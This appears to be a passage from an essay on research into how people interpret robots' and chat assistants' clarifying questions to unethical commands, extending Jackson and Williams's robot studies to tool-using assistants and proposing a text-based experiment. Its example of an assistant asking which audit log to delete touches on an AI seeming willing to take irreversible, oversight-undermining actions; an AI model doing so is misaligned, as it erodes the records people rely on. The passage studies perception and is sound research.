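In 2019, Jackson and Williams wrote that it was unknown whether the effects they had found would arise with technologies other than robots, such as Apple's voice assistant Siri. Results from their written experiments suggest they might, since people who read about a robot with no particular appearance changed their ratings about as much as people who watched the robot Pepper. But the readers were still imagining a machine that could destroy a computer, which an assistant that only produces text cannot do.

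The difference matters less for assistants that can use software tools. OpenAI notes that some of their actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are difficult or impossible to reverse. If an office worker tells such an assistant to delete the audit log and it asks, "The one for March or the one for April?", the exchange has the same form as the one about the two computers. The worker has as much reason to conclude that the assistant would delete at least one of the logs.

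Fluent language might strengthen the inference that a robot asking a clarifying question is willing to comply. Jackson and Williams cite research in which people expected talking robots to be more socially and culturally aware than silent ones. A listener might excuse a misleading question from a robot that says "destroy is forbidden action," since it plainly has a poor command of English. The same question is harder to see as an accident when it comes from an assistant that writes better than most people. But regular users of chat assistants have seen them refuse requests, and may be less likely to take a question as a sign that the assistant will comply.

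The work on language-model systems described here doesn't show which of these tendencies is stronger. Ren and colleagues measured how often the robot succeeded and how much help it needed, and the ASIMOV scores measure whether a model recognizes danger. Neither shows whether listeners thought the system was willing to do wrong, or whether they changed their own view of the act. The Model Spec and Claude's constitution describe what developers want from their models, but not how users interpret the results.

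An experiment on this would be easier to run with a chat assistant than with a robot. Participants in the written studies had to imagine the robot, but people normally use chat assistants through text. Participants could type a scripted request to delete one of two audit logs and receive a question about which log to delete, a question about why they want it deleted, a refusal, or no reply. They would then rate the act and what they expected the assistant to do.
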